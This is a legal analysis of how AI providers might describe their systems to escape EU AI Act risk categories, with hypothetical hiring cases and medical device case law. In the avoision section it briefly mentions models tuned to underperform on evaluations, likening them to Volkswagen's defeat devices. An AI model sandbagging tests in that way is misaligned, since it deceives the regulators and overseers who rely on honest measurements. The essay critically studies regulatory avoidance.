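# Designing AI risk categories that developers cannot escape by how they describe their systems

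## How AI laws sort systems by risk, and how a description can change the category

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) often sort systems by the risk they pose and impose heavier duties on the riskier categories. The fullest example is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and which the European Commission describes as the first comprehensive legal framework for AI. Under the Act, a company that sells software for sorting job applicants' CVs will have to assess risks, keep logs, write detailed documentation and make human oversight possible, while a company that sells a spam filter has none of these duties. A product's category often depends on its stated purpose, which is usually written by the company that makes it.

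Legislators sort AI systems by risk to keep regulation proportionate. AI includes both video games and surgical robots, so a single set of duties would either burden most products too heavily or protect too little against a few. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, reconstruct the reasoning in two steps. The legislature first weighs the harm a kind of system could do to health, safety and fundamental rights against the legitimate purposes the system serves. It then weighs the reduction in risk from regulation against the burden on companies and regulators. It bans systems whose risks are excessive and sets mandatory requirements for those whose risks are significant. Where the burden would outweigh the benefit, it accepts the risk and does not regulate the system.

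The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The legislature judged whole classes of system in advance and wrote descriptions of them, and companies match their products to these descriptions rather than calculating the risk of each one. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the EU has published no method for calculating the risk. A category is therefore a proxy for risk, and a product can leave it without becoming less risky. Since duties grow with the assessed risk, companies have a reason to seek a lower class. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a company adjusts the measurement, or the features that go into it, until the system is rated lower than it should be.

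### The categories of the AI Act

The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act*, a guide for the general public, shows the categories as a pyramid of four levels, from unacceptable risk down to minimal risk. Some legal scholars count only three because they don't regard the transparency duties as a separate level. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their products. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Act regulates systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

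| Category | Examples | Consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work; "nudification" apps | Ban | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for the new bans on sexual imagery |
| High-risk: listed uses (Annex III) | CV-sorting software; credit scoring; exam scoring | Risk management, data quality, logging, documentation, human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
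| High-risk: regulated products (Annex I) | AI safety components in lifts or toys | Broadly the same | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency duties | Chatbots; deep fakes | Disclosure and labelling | 2 August 2026, with a short grace period for some older systems |
| Minimal or no risk | Spam filters; video games | No specific rules | – |
| General-purpose models | OpenAI's GPT models; Google's Gemini | Transparency and copyright rules; risk assessment and mitigation for the most powerful | 2 August 2025 |

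Most of the trouble with descriptions arises in the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) sets out two routes into it. The first covers an AI system that is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU law already requires an outside body to check. The second covers systems with a use listed in Annex III to the Act, which includes recruitment, education, credit and migration. The provider decides whether its system belongs in the category. Market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that check products after they reach the market, supervise that decision. A provider can also conclude that a system with a listed use does only a minor task and is exempt.

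The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. It took effect on 27 July 2026, and its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The standards bodies had missed two deadlines in 2025, according to the European Parliament, and by October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management. Because of the postponement, no provider has yet had to classify a product under the high-risk rules. Many systems already on sale when the rules start will be exempt unless their designs later change significantly, so providers will also have an interest in how they describe updates.

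The law distinguishes a general-purpose AI model, which is the trained component, from an AI system, which is the product built around it, such as a chat assistant. Extra duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations, though a model can also qualify in other ways. An assistant built on such a model is still a system, and it can be high-risk in its own right if its purpose includes a listed use.

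The definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page divide responsibility mainly between two roles. The provider develops a system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation or person that uses a system under its own authority. When a software firm sells a CV-sorting tool to a supermarket chain, the firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer. Most duties fall on the provider. If the chain instead buys a tool meant for another purpose and uses it to sort CVs, the chain becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original firm must then supply documents and technical access, but it can remove this duty with a sentence in the product's papers. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the wording, which exempts a firm that has "clearly specified" that nobody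 is to change its system into a high-risk one.

### Relabelling, redesign, splitting and misstatement

Strategic self-description means describing a system's purpose, function or status so that it falls into a lighter legal category than its use or risk warrants. Developers sometimes change only the description, and sometimes also change the product to support it. It helps to distinguish four moves, because they leave different evidence for an inspector to find.

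Relabelling changes only the words, as when the provider of a tool that scores job applicants starts calling it a productivity aid but leaves the software as it was. Redesign changes the system slightly so that it falls outside a category, as when a developer removes a feature that the law names or stops training a model just short of a threshold. Splitting presents one system as several, each of which seems too minor to matter. Misstatement is a false description, as when a provider writes in the technical file that a tool does not score applicants when it does.

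Tax lawyers have long sorted such conduct into avoidance, which follows the letter of a law but defeats its aim, and evasion, which breaks the law. The Tax Policy Center's *Tax Cheats, Dodgers, Avoiders, And Evaders* gives the legal definition of tax evasion as a "voluntary, intentional violation of a known legal duty". By that definition, a misstatement is evasion if the provider knows it is false. A provider that misreads the list of high-risk uses in good faith may still be in breach of the Act, but it is not evading it. Redesign is avoidance because the new description fits the altered system. Splitting a system is also avoidance if the parts really are separate products. If they work only in combination and the provider tells the authority otherwise, that is evasion.

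Relabelling is harder to classify. Calling a scoring tool a "productivity aid" is vague but not necessarily false. The Act also classifies many systems by their intended purpose, and the evidence of that purpose is largely what the provider has written, so a new label may change the fact that determines the category. It seems best to treat relabelling as avoidance unless the provider denies or leaves out something it has a legal duty to state.

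### Avoision and its three tiers

Because the border between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion is often unclear, writers on tax coined the word "avoision" for conduct near it. The Institute of Economic Affairs in London used the word in the title of a 1979 collection of essays, *Tax avoision* (Ilersic, 1979). Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, apply the idea to the AI Act. They read the law as a security tester reads a computer system, looking for ways a firm might get round it. Their taxonomy includes a strategy only if it complies with the letter of the Act, runs against the Act's intent and makes economic sense for the firm. The first condition limits the taxonomy to lawful conduct, so relabelling, redesign and splitting can all qualify, but deliberate misstatement cannot.

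They arrange the strategies in three tiers, according to how much of the Act still applies to a firm that succeeds.

At the scope tier, a firm tries to avoid the Act altogether. The Act covers machine-based systems with some autonomy and some link to the EU market, and a firm could dispute any of these elements. It could add a human who reviews each output, or wrap an AI model in conventional rule-based software, then argue that the result is not an AI system. Yew and colleagues call the software tactic "reverse AI-washing". A firm could also run its model abroad and let only a human's decision reach people in the EU. As a precedent, Yew and colleagues cite seed producers, who turned to radiation and mutagenic chemicals when the EU began to regulate genetically modified organisms. These methods produced crops with similar qualities that did not legally count as genetically modified.

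The exemptions tier covers firms that fall under the Act but claim an exemption, mainly for scientific research or open-source software. Japan made similar use of a research exemption in the international whaling rules, under which it killed about 330 whales a year.

At the category tier, the firm accepts that the Act applies but aims for a category with lighter obligations. It may present a product for schools as a general-purpose model with incidental educational uses. It may choose the benchmarks on which its model looks weakest, or distil a large model into a smaller one that needs less training compute. It may also describe a system's intended use so narrowly that customers who go beyond it take on the provider's duties. According to Yew and colleagues, Chrysler did something similar when it designed a 2001 car to count as a light truck under American environmental rules.

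Yew and colleagues acknowledge that they found little documented avoision under the Act, which was still new, and that they inferred most of the strategies in their taxonomy from other fields. They do note that companies were already selling products described as general-purpose into education. The precedents are good evidence that firms respond to the exact position of a legal line, but weaker evidence about how often AI companies will do so or whether European courts will let them. In some of the precedents, courts rejected the strategy, as when several American defendants claimed an experimental-use exemption from patent law for projects that earned money. Yew and colleagues also liken models tuned to underperform on tests to Volkswagen's "defeat devices", the software that cut a car's emissions during inspection, but Volkswagen's conduct was illegal, which makes it evasion rather than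 avoision. Direct evidence about the Act's high-risk rules will be slow to arrive because they have been postponed to the end of 2027.

### Four test cases

A drafter can test any proposed risk category on four hypothetical products. Three concern hiring, which the Act lists as a high-risk use, and one concerns the track for general-purpose models.

In case A, a company sells a tool that reads applicants' CVs, compares each one with a job advertisement and ranks them. Recruiters start at the top of the ranking and rarely reach the bottom. In the brochure, manual and technical file, the company calls the product a "document organiser" that sorts files by relevance, and never mentions hiring. Nearly all the customers are recruitment departments. This is the plainest form of relabelling, because the software does exactly what an openly sold CV-ranking tool does.

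Case B is a general assistant that can write, summarise and analyse text. The terms of service forbid customers to use it for hiring, but in sales demonstrations the company's staff show it screening a batch of applications and suggesting whom to interview. This sales pitch is realistic, since the law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that many providers of general-purpose AI explicitly mention human resources and recruitment in their marketing. The provider has given two conflicting descriptions of the system. If the terms take precedence over the demonstrations, an employer that uses the system as demonstrated may have changed its purpose and become the provider itself.

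Case C is an example of splitting. The company sells a complete recruitment system as three modules under separate names. One module extracts qualifications and work history from CVs, another scores how well each candidate matches the vacancy, and the last turns the scores into a shortlist. The documentation describes each module as preparatory to a decision that a human recruiter will make, which echoes the wording of one of the Act's exemptions. Each document may be defensible when read alone, but customers buy all three modules and run them in sequence, which gives them an automatically generated list of people to interview.

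In Case D, the developer redesigns the system instead of describing it with a euphemism. It trains a powerful general-purpose model with slightly fewer than 10²⁵ operations to stay below the threshold. Good data and efficient methods, including training on the outputs of a larger model, make it as capable as models that used more compute and have the extra duties. The developer reports its compute accurately, so an audit of its paperwork would find nothing wrong.

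## Intended purpose: how far the developer's own words decide

Cases A and B both depend on a system's "intended purpose". The AI Act defines the term in Article 3(12) and borrowed it from EU product safety law, where makers of medical devices have long argued over it.

### The definition in Article 3(12)

Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider intends for it, including "the specific context and conditions of use", as specified in the instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and the technical documentation.

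Classification depends only on the provider's intention. If a recruitment agency buys a text-sorting tool and plans to rank applicants with it, that plan does not affect how the provider has to classify the tool. The listed use does not have to be the system's main use. Where the list concerns the evaluation of individuals, the European Commission asks in its draft guidelines only whether that evaluation is among the system's intended uses.

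The intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use, so a provider can also narrow the purpose by limiting those conditions. The Commission's example is a system that assesses companies' creditworthiness from their balance sheets. Credit scoring of people is a listed use, but this system falls outside the list as long as the provider does not intend it to evaluate anyone's personal finances. Two very similar programs could therefore fall into different categories because their providers wrote different conditions of use.

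The definition is somewhat resistant to relabelling because the documents that count have different readers. Users read the instructions, buyers read the sales materials, and inspectors are the most likely readers of the technical documentation. A company that wants to hide a hiring tool from the authorities still has to tell recruiters what the tool does, and what it tells them is evidence of the tool's purpose. The word "statements" probably also covers a salesperson's remarks in a demonstration, though an inspector may struggle to prove them months later.

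Everything on the list nevertheless comes from the provider. The list omits the software's design, its customer base and its actual use. This allows two readings. On the narrower one, the documents determine the intended purpose, so a use that appears in none of them is not an intended use. On the wider one, the intended purpose is what the provider intends, and the documents are the usual evidence of it, so an authority could add other evidence. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) write in *Regulating AI Agents* that it is unsettled whether a provider's own description is enough to avoid the high-risk category or whether authorities may look at how customers actually use a system.

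The provider has to decide whether its system is high-risk before putting it on the market. The Commission notes that a tool can be high-risk before anyone has used it, so a program sold openly for ranking CVs has to meet the requirements on the day it goes on sale. Classifying systems this early gives companies certainty, but the provider has to do it when there is the least evidence of how the system is actually used.

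### Reasonably foreseeable misuse

Article 3(13) defines a second term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", as use that does not accord with the intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Misuse in this sense does not require bad behaviour. It includes an office manager pasting thirty CVs into an assistant sold for writing up meetings and asking it for the best five.

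Misuse is by definition outside a system's intended purpose, so it cannot make a system high-risk and matters only once the system is in that category. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that Article 9(2)(b) requires providers to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse, but that Article 9 applies only to high-risk systems. The maker of a recruitment tool must therefore consider uses it never intended, while the maker of the meeting assistant has no duty under that article to consider recruitment.

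*AI Agents Under EU Law* also advises providers of AI agents (systems that can carry out a series of actions with little supervision) to ask at the classification stage what deployers will do with the product and which uses are reasonably foreseeable. This is prudent business advice, but it goes too far as an account of Article 3(12), because a use can be foreseeable and still fall outside the intended purpose.

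### The Commission's draft guidelines

The Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, address how much a provider can achieve by its choice of words. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation on them ran until 23 July 2026, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a page on its help site for the Act, still presents the text as a draft. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a blog post from a compliance software vendor, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. It also predicts that market surveillance authorities will start from the Commission's reading, so a provider that departs from it will need to document its reasons.

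Under paragraph 11, providers are asked to describe the system's functions and to leave "no ambiguity regarding its scope and its intended use". Paragraph 12 covers products with many uses and contains two relevant rules.

The European Commission will treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider's materials present the system as useful across many contexts and functions and do not consistently limit it or exclude those uses. This applies "in particular" where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. On this view, a company that advertises a general assistant for "any office task" and never mentions hiring has a high-risk product.

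A provider cannot escape high-risk classification merely by stating, for example in its terms of service, that it excludes high-risk uses if its "overall presentation, examples, or product positioning" in effect provides for or promotes them. Any limits on use must be clear, concrete and coherent across all the provider's materials. The Commission counts contracts, terms of service and usage policies among these materials, although Article 3(12) does not name them.

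Paragraphs 77 and 78 seem to support the opposite view. There the Commission equates "intended to be used", which appears in nearly all Annex III entries, with the purpose "as defined by the provider". If that purpose includes none of the listed uses, the system cannot be high-risk under the annex. In paragraph 70 the Commission calls the purpose "the only relevant determinant" and adds that adding a human reviewer doesn't change it.

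### Do the paragraphs fit together?

A provider's own words mostly decide a system's intended purpose, if they include everything the provider tells the market and not just the statement it writes for inspectors. Paragraph 12 explains how to identify the purpose, and paragraph 77 explains what follows from it. The rule on disclaimers is consistent with this reading, since the statutory definition includes promotional material. When the terms of service conflict with the sales pitch, the Commission lets the wider description prevail.

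The rule on breadth is harder to reconcile with the Act. "Any office task" can fairly be read to include sorting applications, but the Commission supports its presumption by pointing to what the system can do and what its users can be expected to do, and Article 3(12) mentions neither. Foreseeability also has opposite effects depending on how the provider describes the product. A foreseeable use in hiring is part of the purpose if the provider has described the product broadly and did not exclude hiring, but it is misuse, and outside the purpose, if the provider has consistently ruled it out. A court could accept this as a sensible way to interpret vague descriptions, though a provider would no doubt argue that non-binding guidelines cannot add a criterion the legislature left out.

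Gardhouse and colleagues welcome the draft as much-needed clarity, but they summarise it more strictly than its wording supports. They say a disclaimer fails where the materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Under the draft, those tests are part of the rule on breadth, and a disclaimer fails when the provider's presentation promotes the excluded use. The difference matters for a company whose documents all forbid using its product for hiring, and that never demonstrates this use but knows customers do it anyway. Its product might be high-risk under their summary but probably isn't under the draft's text.

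| How the provider presents the system | Likely result under the draft |
|---|---|
| It names a listed use, alone or among others | High-risk, unless an exemption applies |
| It describes a broad range of uses and excludes nothing | High-risk, especially if listed uses are feasible and foreseeable |
| It excludes listed uses in the terms but promotes them elsewhere | High-risk |
| It excludes listed uses consistently, but customers adopt them anyway | Not high-risk for the original provider |
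| It describes one narrow function in neutral words and stays silent about the listed use | Unclear |

The fourth row shows the limit of the Commission's approach. Paragraph 12 requires the provider's documents to agree with one another, but not with the facts. The provider does not have to block the excluded use technically, check who is buying, or revise its description when it learns what customers are doing. Careless wording will be caught, but a good compliance department can remove every mention of hiring. The draft itself creates some of the pressure to do this, because it treats a general assistant with no exclusions as high-risk by default. The same exclusions can also free the provider from its duty to help customers who adapt the system.

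### Medical devices in the EU Court of Justice

Medical device law has dealt with the same problem for longer. A hospital thermometer and a laboratory thermometer may be physically alike, and EU law has distinguished such products by the use their manufacturer intends. In three judgments, the Court of Justice has worked out how far that intention determines a product's classification.

The earliest case, *Brain Products* (C-219/11), concerned ActiveTwo, a system that records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. Covington's *CJEU clarifies medical device borderline* (2012) describes it as a product for cognitive science researchers, not designed for diagnosis or treatment. Its Dutch maker, BioSemi, stated on its website that the product was not for medical use, according to Building Better Healthcare's *Court ruling on medical device classification closes regulatory loophole*.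 A competitor, Brain Products, sued in Germany, arguing that such a system needed certification as a medical device regardless of what BioSemi intended. The lower courts disagreed, and the German Federal Court of Justice asked the EU court for a ruling.

The EU court sided with BioSemi. A product that its manufacturer does not intend for a medical purpose falls outside the directive, even if it does something the directive lists, such as investigating a physiological process. This result makes sense because, as the Advocate General (who advises the court before it decides) had observed, a purely objective test would make it impossible to market products designed for research.

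The Advocate General also saw a danger in relying on the manufacturer's word. William Fry's *Advocate General clarifies definition of medical devices* reports his view that a product which by its very nature can serve only medical purposes is a medical device, even if the manufacturer does not describe it as one. His opinion does not bind the court, but the idea is useful for drafting risk categories because it lets manufacturers choose among a product's real uses without letting them deny a product's only use.

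In *Snitem* (C-329/16), decided in 2017, the court applied the purpose test to software that helps doctors prescribe by using patient data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. The court held that such software is a medical device, and Agence Europe's *Court says medical prescription support software are medical devices* adds that the software need not act directly on the human body. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2018) identifies two conditions that must both be met, one about the manufacturer's objective and one about the resulting action. Software used in a medical setting qualifies only if the manufacturer has given it a specifically medical purpose.

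In July 2026 the court returned to the subject in *Diagramm Halbach* (C-427/24), a dispute over blank wristbands for hospital patients. Cuatrecasas' *Is my product a medical device?* (2026) explains that hospitals could print names, numbers or barcodes on them. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the promotional material cited statistics on medical errors and claimed that good wristbands help staff give the right drug to the right patient. A German association against unfair competition took these claims to indicate a medical purpose and sued the seller, which had not checked whether the wristbands carried the "CE" mark that certified devices need.

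The wristbands were not medical devices. The law firm Bird & Bird explains in *Is your healthcare AI tool a medical device?* that promotional statements are not enough to make a product a medical device, because it must also objectively perform, or be able to perform, a medical function. Heuking (2026), another law firm, notes that some makers of similar wristbands had apparently added the CE mark purely for marketing. Companies sometimes describe their products as belonging to the stricter category because it impresses customers.

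*Diagramm Halbach* shows that European courts now look past the manufacturer's words to the product's function, but only to exclude products from the medical device category. A medical device must have both a medical purpose and a medical function, so a maker can't turn a strip of plastic into one just by describing it that way. The functional test doesn't stop a maker from keeping a working diagnostic tool out of the category by denying that it has a medical purpose. If legislators copied this structure into AI law, a provider could escape a risk category if its system lacked either the stated purpose or the function, rather than the stated purpose alone. To catch a mislabelled CV-ranker, the law would have to treat function as an alternative to stated purpose, or at least as evidence that the stated purpose is untrue.

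### Objective intent in the United States

American device law uses function in this second way. Lawyers distinguish subjective intent, which is what a person had in mind, from objective intent, which is what an outsider would infer from that person's words and conduct. The federal regulation on intended uses of devices, 21 CFR 801.4, adopts the objective kind. The maker's words are one kind of evidence of its intent, and regulators may also use the product's design and the circumstances in which the maker distributes it.

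Since an amendment in 2021 to the regulation, a maker of an authorised device does not "intend" a new use merely because it knows that doctors have adopted it. Doctors often use products in unapproved ways, and a company would otherwise break the law just by learning that they had done so. Knowledge can still count alongside other evidence. This limit would suit AI law as well.

A dispute over a "wellness" product has tested this approach in the United States. American medical device law exempts software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. Whoop, which makes a fitness band, offered a feature that estimates the wearer's blood pressure and presented it as a wellness product. In July 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent the company a warning letter. The agency argued that estimating blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing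 high or low blood pressure, so calling the feature "wellness" did not exempt it. This is close to the Advocate General's argument in *Brain Products* that some functions have an inherent purpose.

Six months later the FDA softened its position. Its revised guidance on general wellness products, issued in January 2026, allows some non-invasive wearables to report blood pressure as wellness products if, among other conditions, the maker intends the reading only for wellness and makes no diagnostic claims. Under the guidance, the words on the package count for much more than they did in the letter. Neither document is a court ruling, and it may well be sensible to let people see a rough blood pressure reading without a long approval process. Objective intent is harder for a company to manipulate than a test based on documents, but the episode shows that it also gives the regulator more discretion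 to widen or narrow a category.

### Arguments for and against purpose tests

The best argument for classifying AI systems by purpose is that their risk depends heavily on their use. A program that ranks texts by similarity is harmless when it recommends recipes but consequential when it determines whose application a recruiter reads. A law based only on the program would have to burden both uses or neither. *AI Agents Under EU Law* states that an agent's classification depends on its application domain, not its architecture.

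This seems right, but it supports a test based on use, and the provider's statement is only a forecast of use. That forecast is reliable for a lift sensor, which can do little else, but it can be almost useless for a general assistant. A job applicant whose CV the assistant ranks last bears the same risk whether or not the manual mentions hiring. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the adaptability of agents makes it difficult to determine their context of use in advance, and warn that systems with a large effect on people could therefore fall outside the Act's main obligations.

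Defenders of purpose tests can answer that the provider is best placed to forecast how its system will be used, because it chooses its customers, sets its prices, trains its sales staff and usually knows whom it is building for. That is plausible for specialised software but less so higher up the supply chain, where a model developer often can't foresee every product that someone will build on its model. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that the companies behind general-purpose models have the most technical expertise, while the firms that build systems on those models, and the deployers, understand the particular setting better.

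Where the provider does know its market, that knowledge is a reason to consider evidence beyond its documents. If 95% of the buyers are recruitment departments, the provider almost certainly knows it. Yet on the narrower reading of Article 3(12), the customer list has no bearing on the intended purpose unless the sales materials mention recruiters. The argument from knowledge therefore leads towards something like the American rule.

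The remaining defence of relying on the developer's stated purpose is that it is fair. A company that sells kitchen knives should not be held responsible for stabbings, and BioSemi should not have had to certify a research instrument because a hospital might buy one. If every conceivable use counted, almost any capable AI product would be classed as high-risk. The category would no longer separate riskier products from the rest, and small developers would face duties designed for recruitment software.

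Few critics want every conceivable use to count, though. "Misuse" covers both rare abuse that a provider could not have prevented and the ordinary use that earns it most of its revenue. Fairness is a reason to excuse the provider for rare abuse, but a much weaker one when the provider profits from a use that its terms of service forbid, particularly if the prohibition shifts the legal duties to a customer who is less able to carry them out. Gardhouse and colleagues note that American software companies have at times shifted risk management onto end users who had little practical control over the risk.

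These arguments support asking what a system is for, but they give little support for letting the provider's documents alone settle the answer. A drafter could keep the purpose test, add design and patterns of sale to the list of evidence, and copy the American safeguard that knowledge of a use is not enough by itself. Companies would lose some certainty, and an honest maker whose product attracts unexpected customers would have to explain more.

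### Cases A and B

Case B, the general assistant, is easier to decide. Its terms of service conflict with its sales demonstrations, which is almost exactly the situation in paragraph 12, where a bare exclusion fails because the provider's examples promote the excluded use. The demonstrations are also promotional statements under Article 3(12), so the result does not depend on the guidelines keeping their present form. Under the draft, the assistant is high-risk even though hiring is only one of its many uses, and the provider cannot leave the whole burden to employers who use it as shown.

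The company can change that result fairly easily by cancelling the demonstration and repeating the exclusion in the manual and the brochure. Under paragraphs 12 and 77 the assistant would then probably fall outside the high-risk category, even though the company could go on selling the same software to the same employers. It could no longer advertise to recruiters, but a company whose assistant has many other markets could do without that advertising. A rule that made the exclusion depend on some real effort to prevent the use, such as refusing requests to rank applicants, would be harder to satisfy with words alone.

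In Case A, the "document organiser", the provider's documents are consistent. The rule on disclaimers does not apply because there is no disclaimer. The rule on breadth fits badly because the provider claims a single function. An authority could argue that "documents" covers every context in which people sort documents, including recruitment, and that the provider has failed to exclude recruitment. The provider would answer that the Commission wrote the rule for products with a generality of functions. It could add, by analogy with *Snitem*, that use in a recruitment setting is not enough unless the maker has defined a specific purpose.

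Paragraph 11 supports a better argument. A complete description of this product's functions would have to mention that it takes a CV and a job advertisement as inputs and returns a ranking, and a reader could tell from this that the product is for hiring, even if the description never used the word. If the technical file leaves out the job advertisement, the description is ambiguous in the way the Commission warns against. But the guidelines do not bind the company, and the Act's detailed documentation duties apply to systems that are already high-risk. An inspector could also look for sales emails and recordings of calls. Recruiters rarely buy a product they think only organises documents, so somebody at the company has probably told them what it does. Such statements count under Article 3(12) even if the brochure leaves this out.

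Under the American rule, the inspector would not need the emails, because an outsider would infer the purpose from the product's design, which compares applicants with vacancies, and from its distribution, which is almost entirely to recruitment departments. The Advocate General's test in *Brain Products* leads to the same result, because ranking CVs against a job advertisement has hardly any use except choosing whom to hire. Under the AI Act, the outcome of Case A depends on whether the Court of Justice will let an authority prove a provider's intention with evidence that the provider did not write.

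## Exemptions a developer can claim by description

A provider can move even a system with a sensitive purpose out of its risk category by describing it so that it fits an exemption. The AI Act has exemptions for minor tasks within a listed use, for scientific research and for open-source software. All of them have sensible reasons, but they differ in how much they depend on the developer's own account rather than on facts an outsider can check.

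### The Article 6(3) filter

Recruitment software includes programs that rank applicants and programs that only turn scanned CVs into searchable text. Regulating the text converter like the ranking tool would cost its maker a lot and do little to protect applicants. Article 6(3), known as the filter, therefore lets a provider exempt a system with a listed use if it is intended for one of four kinds of minor task. The European Commission says in its draft guidelines that such a system typically does not materially influence a decision, and it gives examples of systems that meet each condition and systems that do not.

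| The system is intended to | Inside the exemption | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Perform a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful", or ranking them |
| Improve the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed text | Checking a person's decision and offering a substantially different one |
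| Detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Analysing officials' completed eligibility checks for quality control | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| Perform a preparatory task | Giving a benefits official references to the relevant law | Recommending an outcome in a particular case |

A provider needs to meet only one condition and does not have to show separately that the system is safe. The Commission accepts that an exempt system may still carry some risk, but it requires the conditions to be read narrowly because the filter is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights.

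All four conditions refer to what the system is intended to do, so the provider's description helps decide both whether the system has a listed use and how large a part it plays in that use. The provider also applies the filter itself. It writes an assessment that names the condition it relies on and explains why the system does no profiling. It keeps the assessment ready for inspectors and registers the system in an EU database. Yew and colleagues note that several scholars have criticised this reliance on self-assessment.

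Some of the conditions are easier to check from outside than others. An inspector can test for a narrow procedural task by feeding the system sample files and looking at the output. If the system returns a score or a ranking, the task is not procedural, even if the manual says it is. The conditions on finished human work and past decisions are harder to verify because they depend on timing. A provider can write that recruiters should reach their own decision before they open the tool, but it usually cannot see whether they do. The condition on preparatory tasks is also hard to verify, because the Commission makes it depend on the task's role in the decision and its closeness to the final human judgement, and both may vary between customers.

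A drafter could strengthen the timing conditions by requiring the software to enforce them. For example, a tool for checking finished decisions could withhold its output until the recruiter has recorded a decision.

### Profiling always removes the exemption

The filter does not exempt a system that profiles people, even if the system meets one of the four conditions. The Act uses the definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, health or reliability. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve any prediction or judgement about them. A customs system that assesses the risk of consignments does not profile people, because it evaluates goods.

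The Commission's example of profiling is less obvious. A company uses a system to find inconsistencies in its hiring decisions before recruitment is complete, and the system evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics in the process. The system might meet the condition on decision patterns, but it remains high-risk because it profiles the recruiters.

The profiling rule is probably the filter's best protection against redescription, because it applies where a system "performs" profiling, while the four conditions concern what a system is "intended" to do. An authority can therefore start from what the system does. The Commission blurs this difference somewhat by telling providers to determine whether their system "is intended to be used" to evaluate personal aspects, and the definition of profiling also refers to an objective. Even so, the maker of a program that takes a CV and a vacancy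 and returns a suitability score would struggle to name an objective other than evaluating personal aspects.

In Case A, the filter would not help the provider once an authority had established that the "document organiser" was for hiring, because the tool ranks people by their apparent suitability for a job, which is profiling. The provider's only real hope is to keep the product off the list of high-risk uses. The same applies to the assistant in Case B when it suggests whom to interview.

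Case C is more complicated because its three modules do different things. The module that extracts qualifications from CVs has a good claim to the exemption if an authority assesses it alone, because the Act's preamble gives converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. The scoring module has no such claim because it profiles applicants. The third module sorts judgements about people into a list of whom to interview, though the provider may say it only sorts numbers. The Commission would in any case assess the three modules together, under a rule against splitting that belongs with the anti-circumvention clauses.

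### Why a human reviewer does not lower the category

A provider may also argue that its system is harmless because a person makes the final decision. The Commission rejects this as a general argument, because a system that ranks CVs still has the purpose of selecting applicants even when a recruiter makes the final decision.

Accepting the argument would also make the law circular. High-risk systems must have human oversight, among other requirements. If having a reviewer took a system out of the category, a provider could add a token reviewer and escape all the other requirements, including the duty to make the oversight effective. Yew and colleagues point out that people tend to rely too heavily on AI advice and often pass on its errors and biases. A reviewer with no training, time or explanation of the ranking may therefore change very little.

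The reviewer's role can still be relevant under the filter because it helps show what is left for the system to do. If recruiters read every CV in full and the software only checks their finished notes for contradictions, the software's task is small. But if they read only the ten CVs at the top of the software's list, the software has in effect rejected everyone else. The provider can describe both arrangements as "human-led", so an inspector would need to know how recruiters actually work.

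Other laws may leave more room for this tactic. Yew and colleagues cite an argument that, in the United States, makers of medical technology can sometimes avoid regulation by having a health professional review the output. They also report that Workday, a recruiting platform, has proposed policies that would cover AI only when it is a "controlling" factor in a consequential decision. Under that definition, a company could argue that its rankings merely inform a recruiter who remains in control.

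### The research exemption

Article 2(6) goes further than the filter because it exempts a system or model from the whole Act. The exemption applies to AI that a developer has "specifically developed" and brought into use "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The legislature wanted to support innovation and respect the freedom of science. A laboratory that builds a model to study how models fail has no product to certify, and product paperwork would slow it down without protecting customers.

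The wording is fairly narrow. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, reads "specifically" and "sole" to mean that the developer must build the system for research alone and use it for nothing else. The preamble confirms that any other AI system used for research remains subject to the Act (reproduced in the AI Act Explorer). A commercial assistant is therefore not exempt just because a chemist uses it to plan experiments. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes a less certain case, where a developer builds a system for practical use and later redirects it exclusively to research.

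The word "scientific" causes more difficulty, because the Act does not define it. Liane Colonna, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, argued in 2023 that the exemption could enable regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging an activity so that lighter rules apply to it. *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023), Aalborg University's announcement of a seminar by Colonna, summarises her argument. Modern research often crosses disciplines and involves both public bodies and private companies. A law that overlooks this complexity leaves gaps and ambiguities that both can use to avoid their duties.

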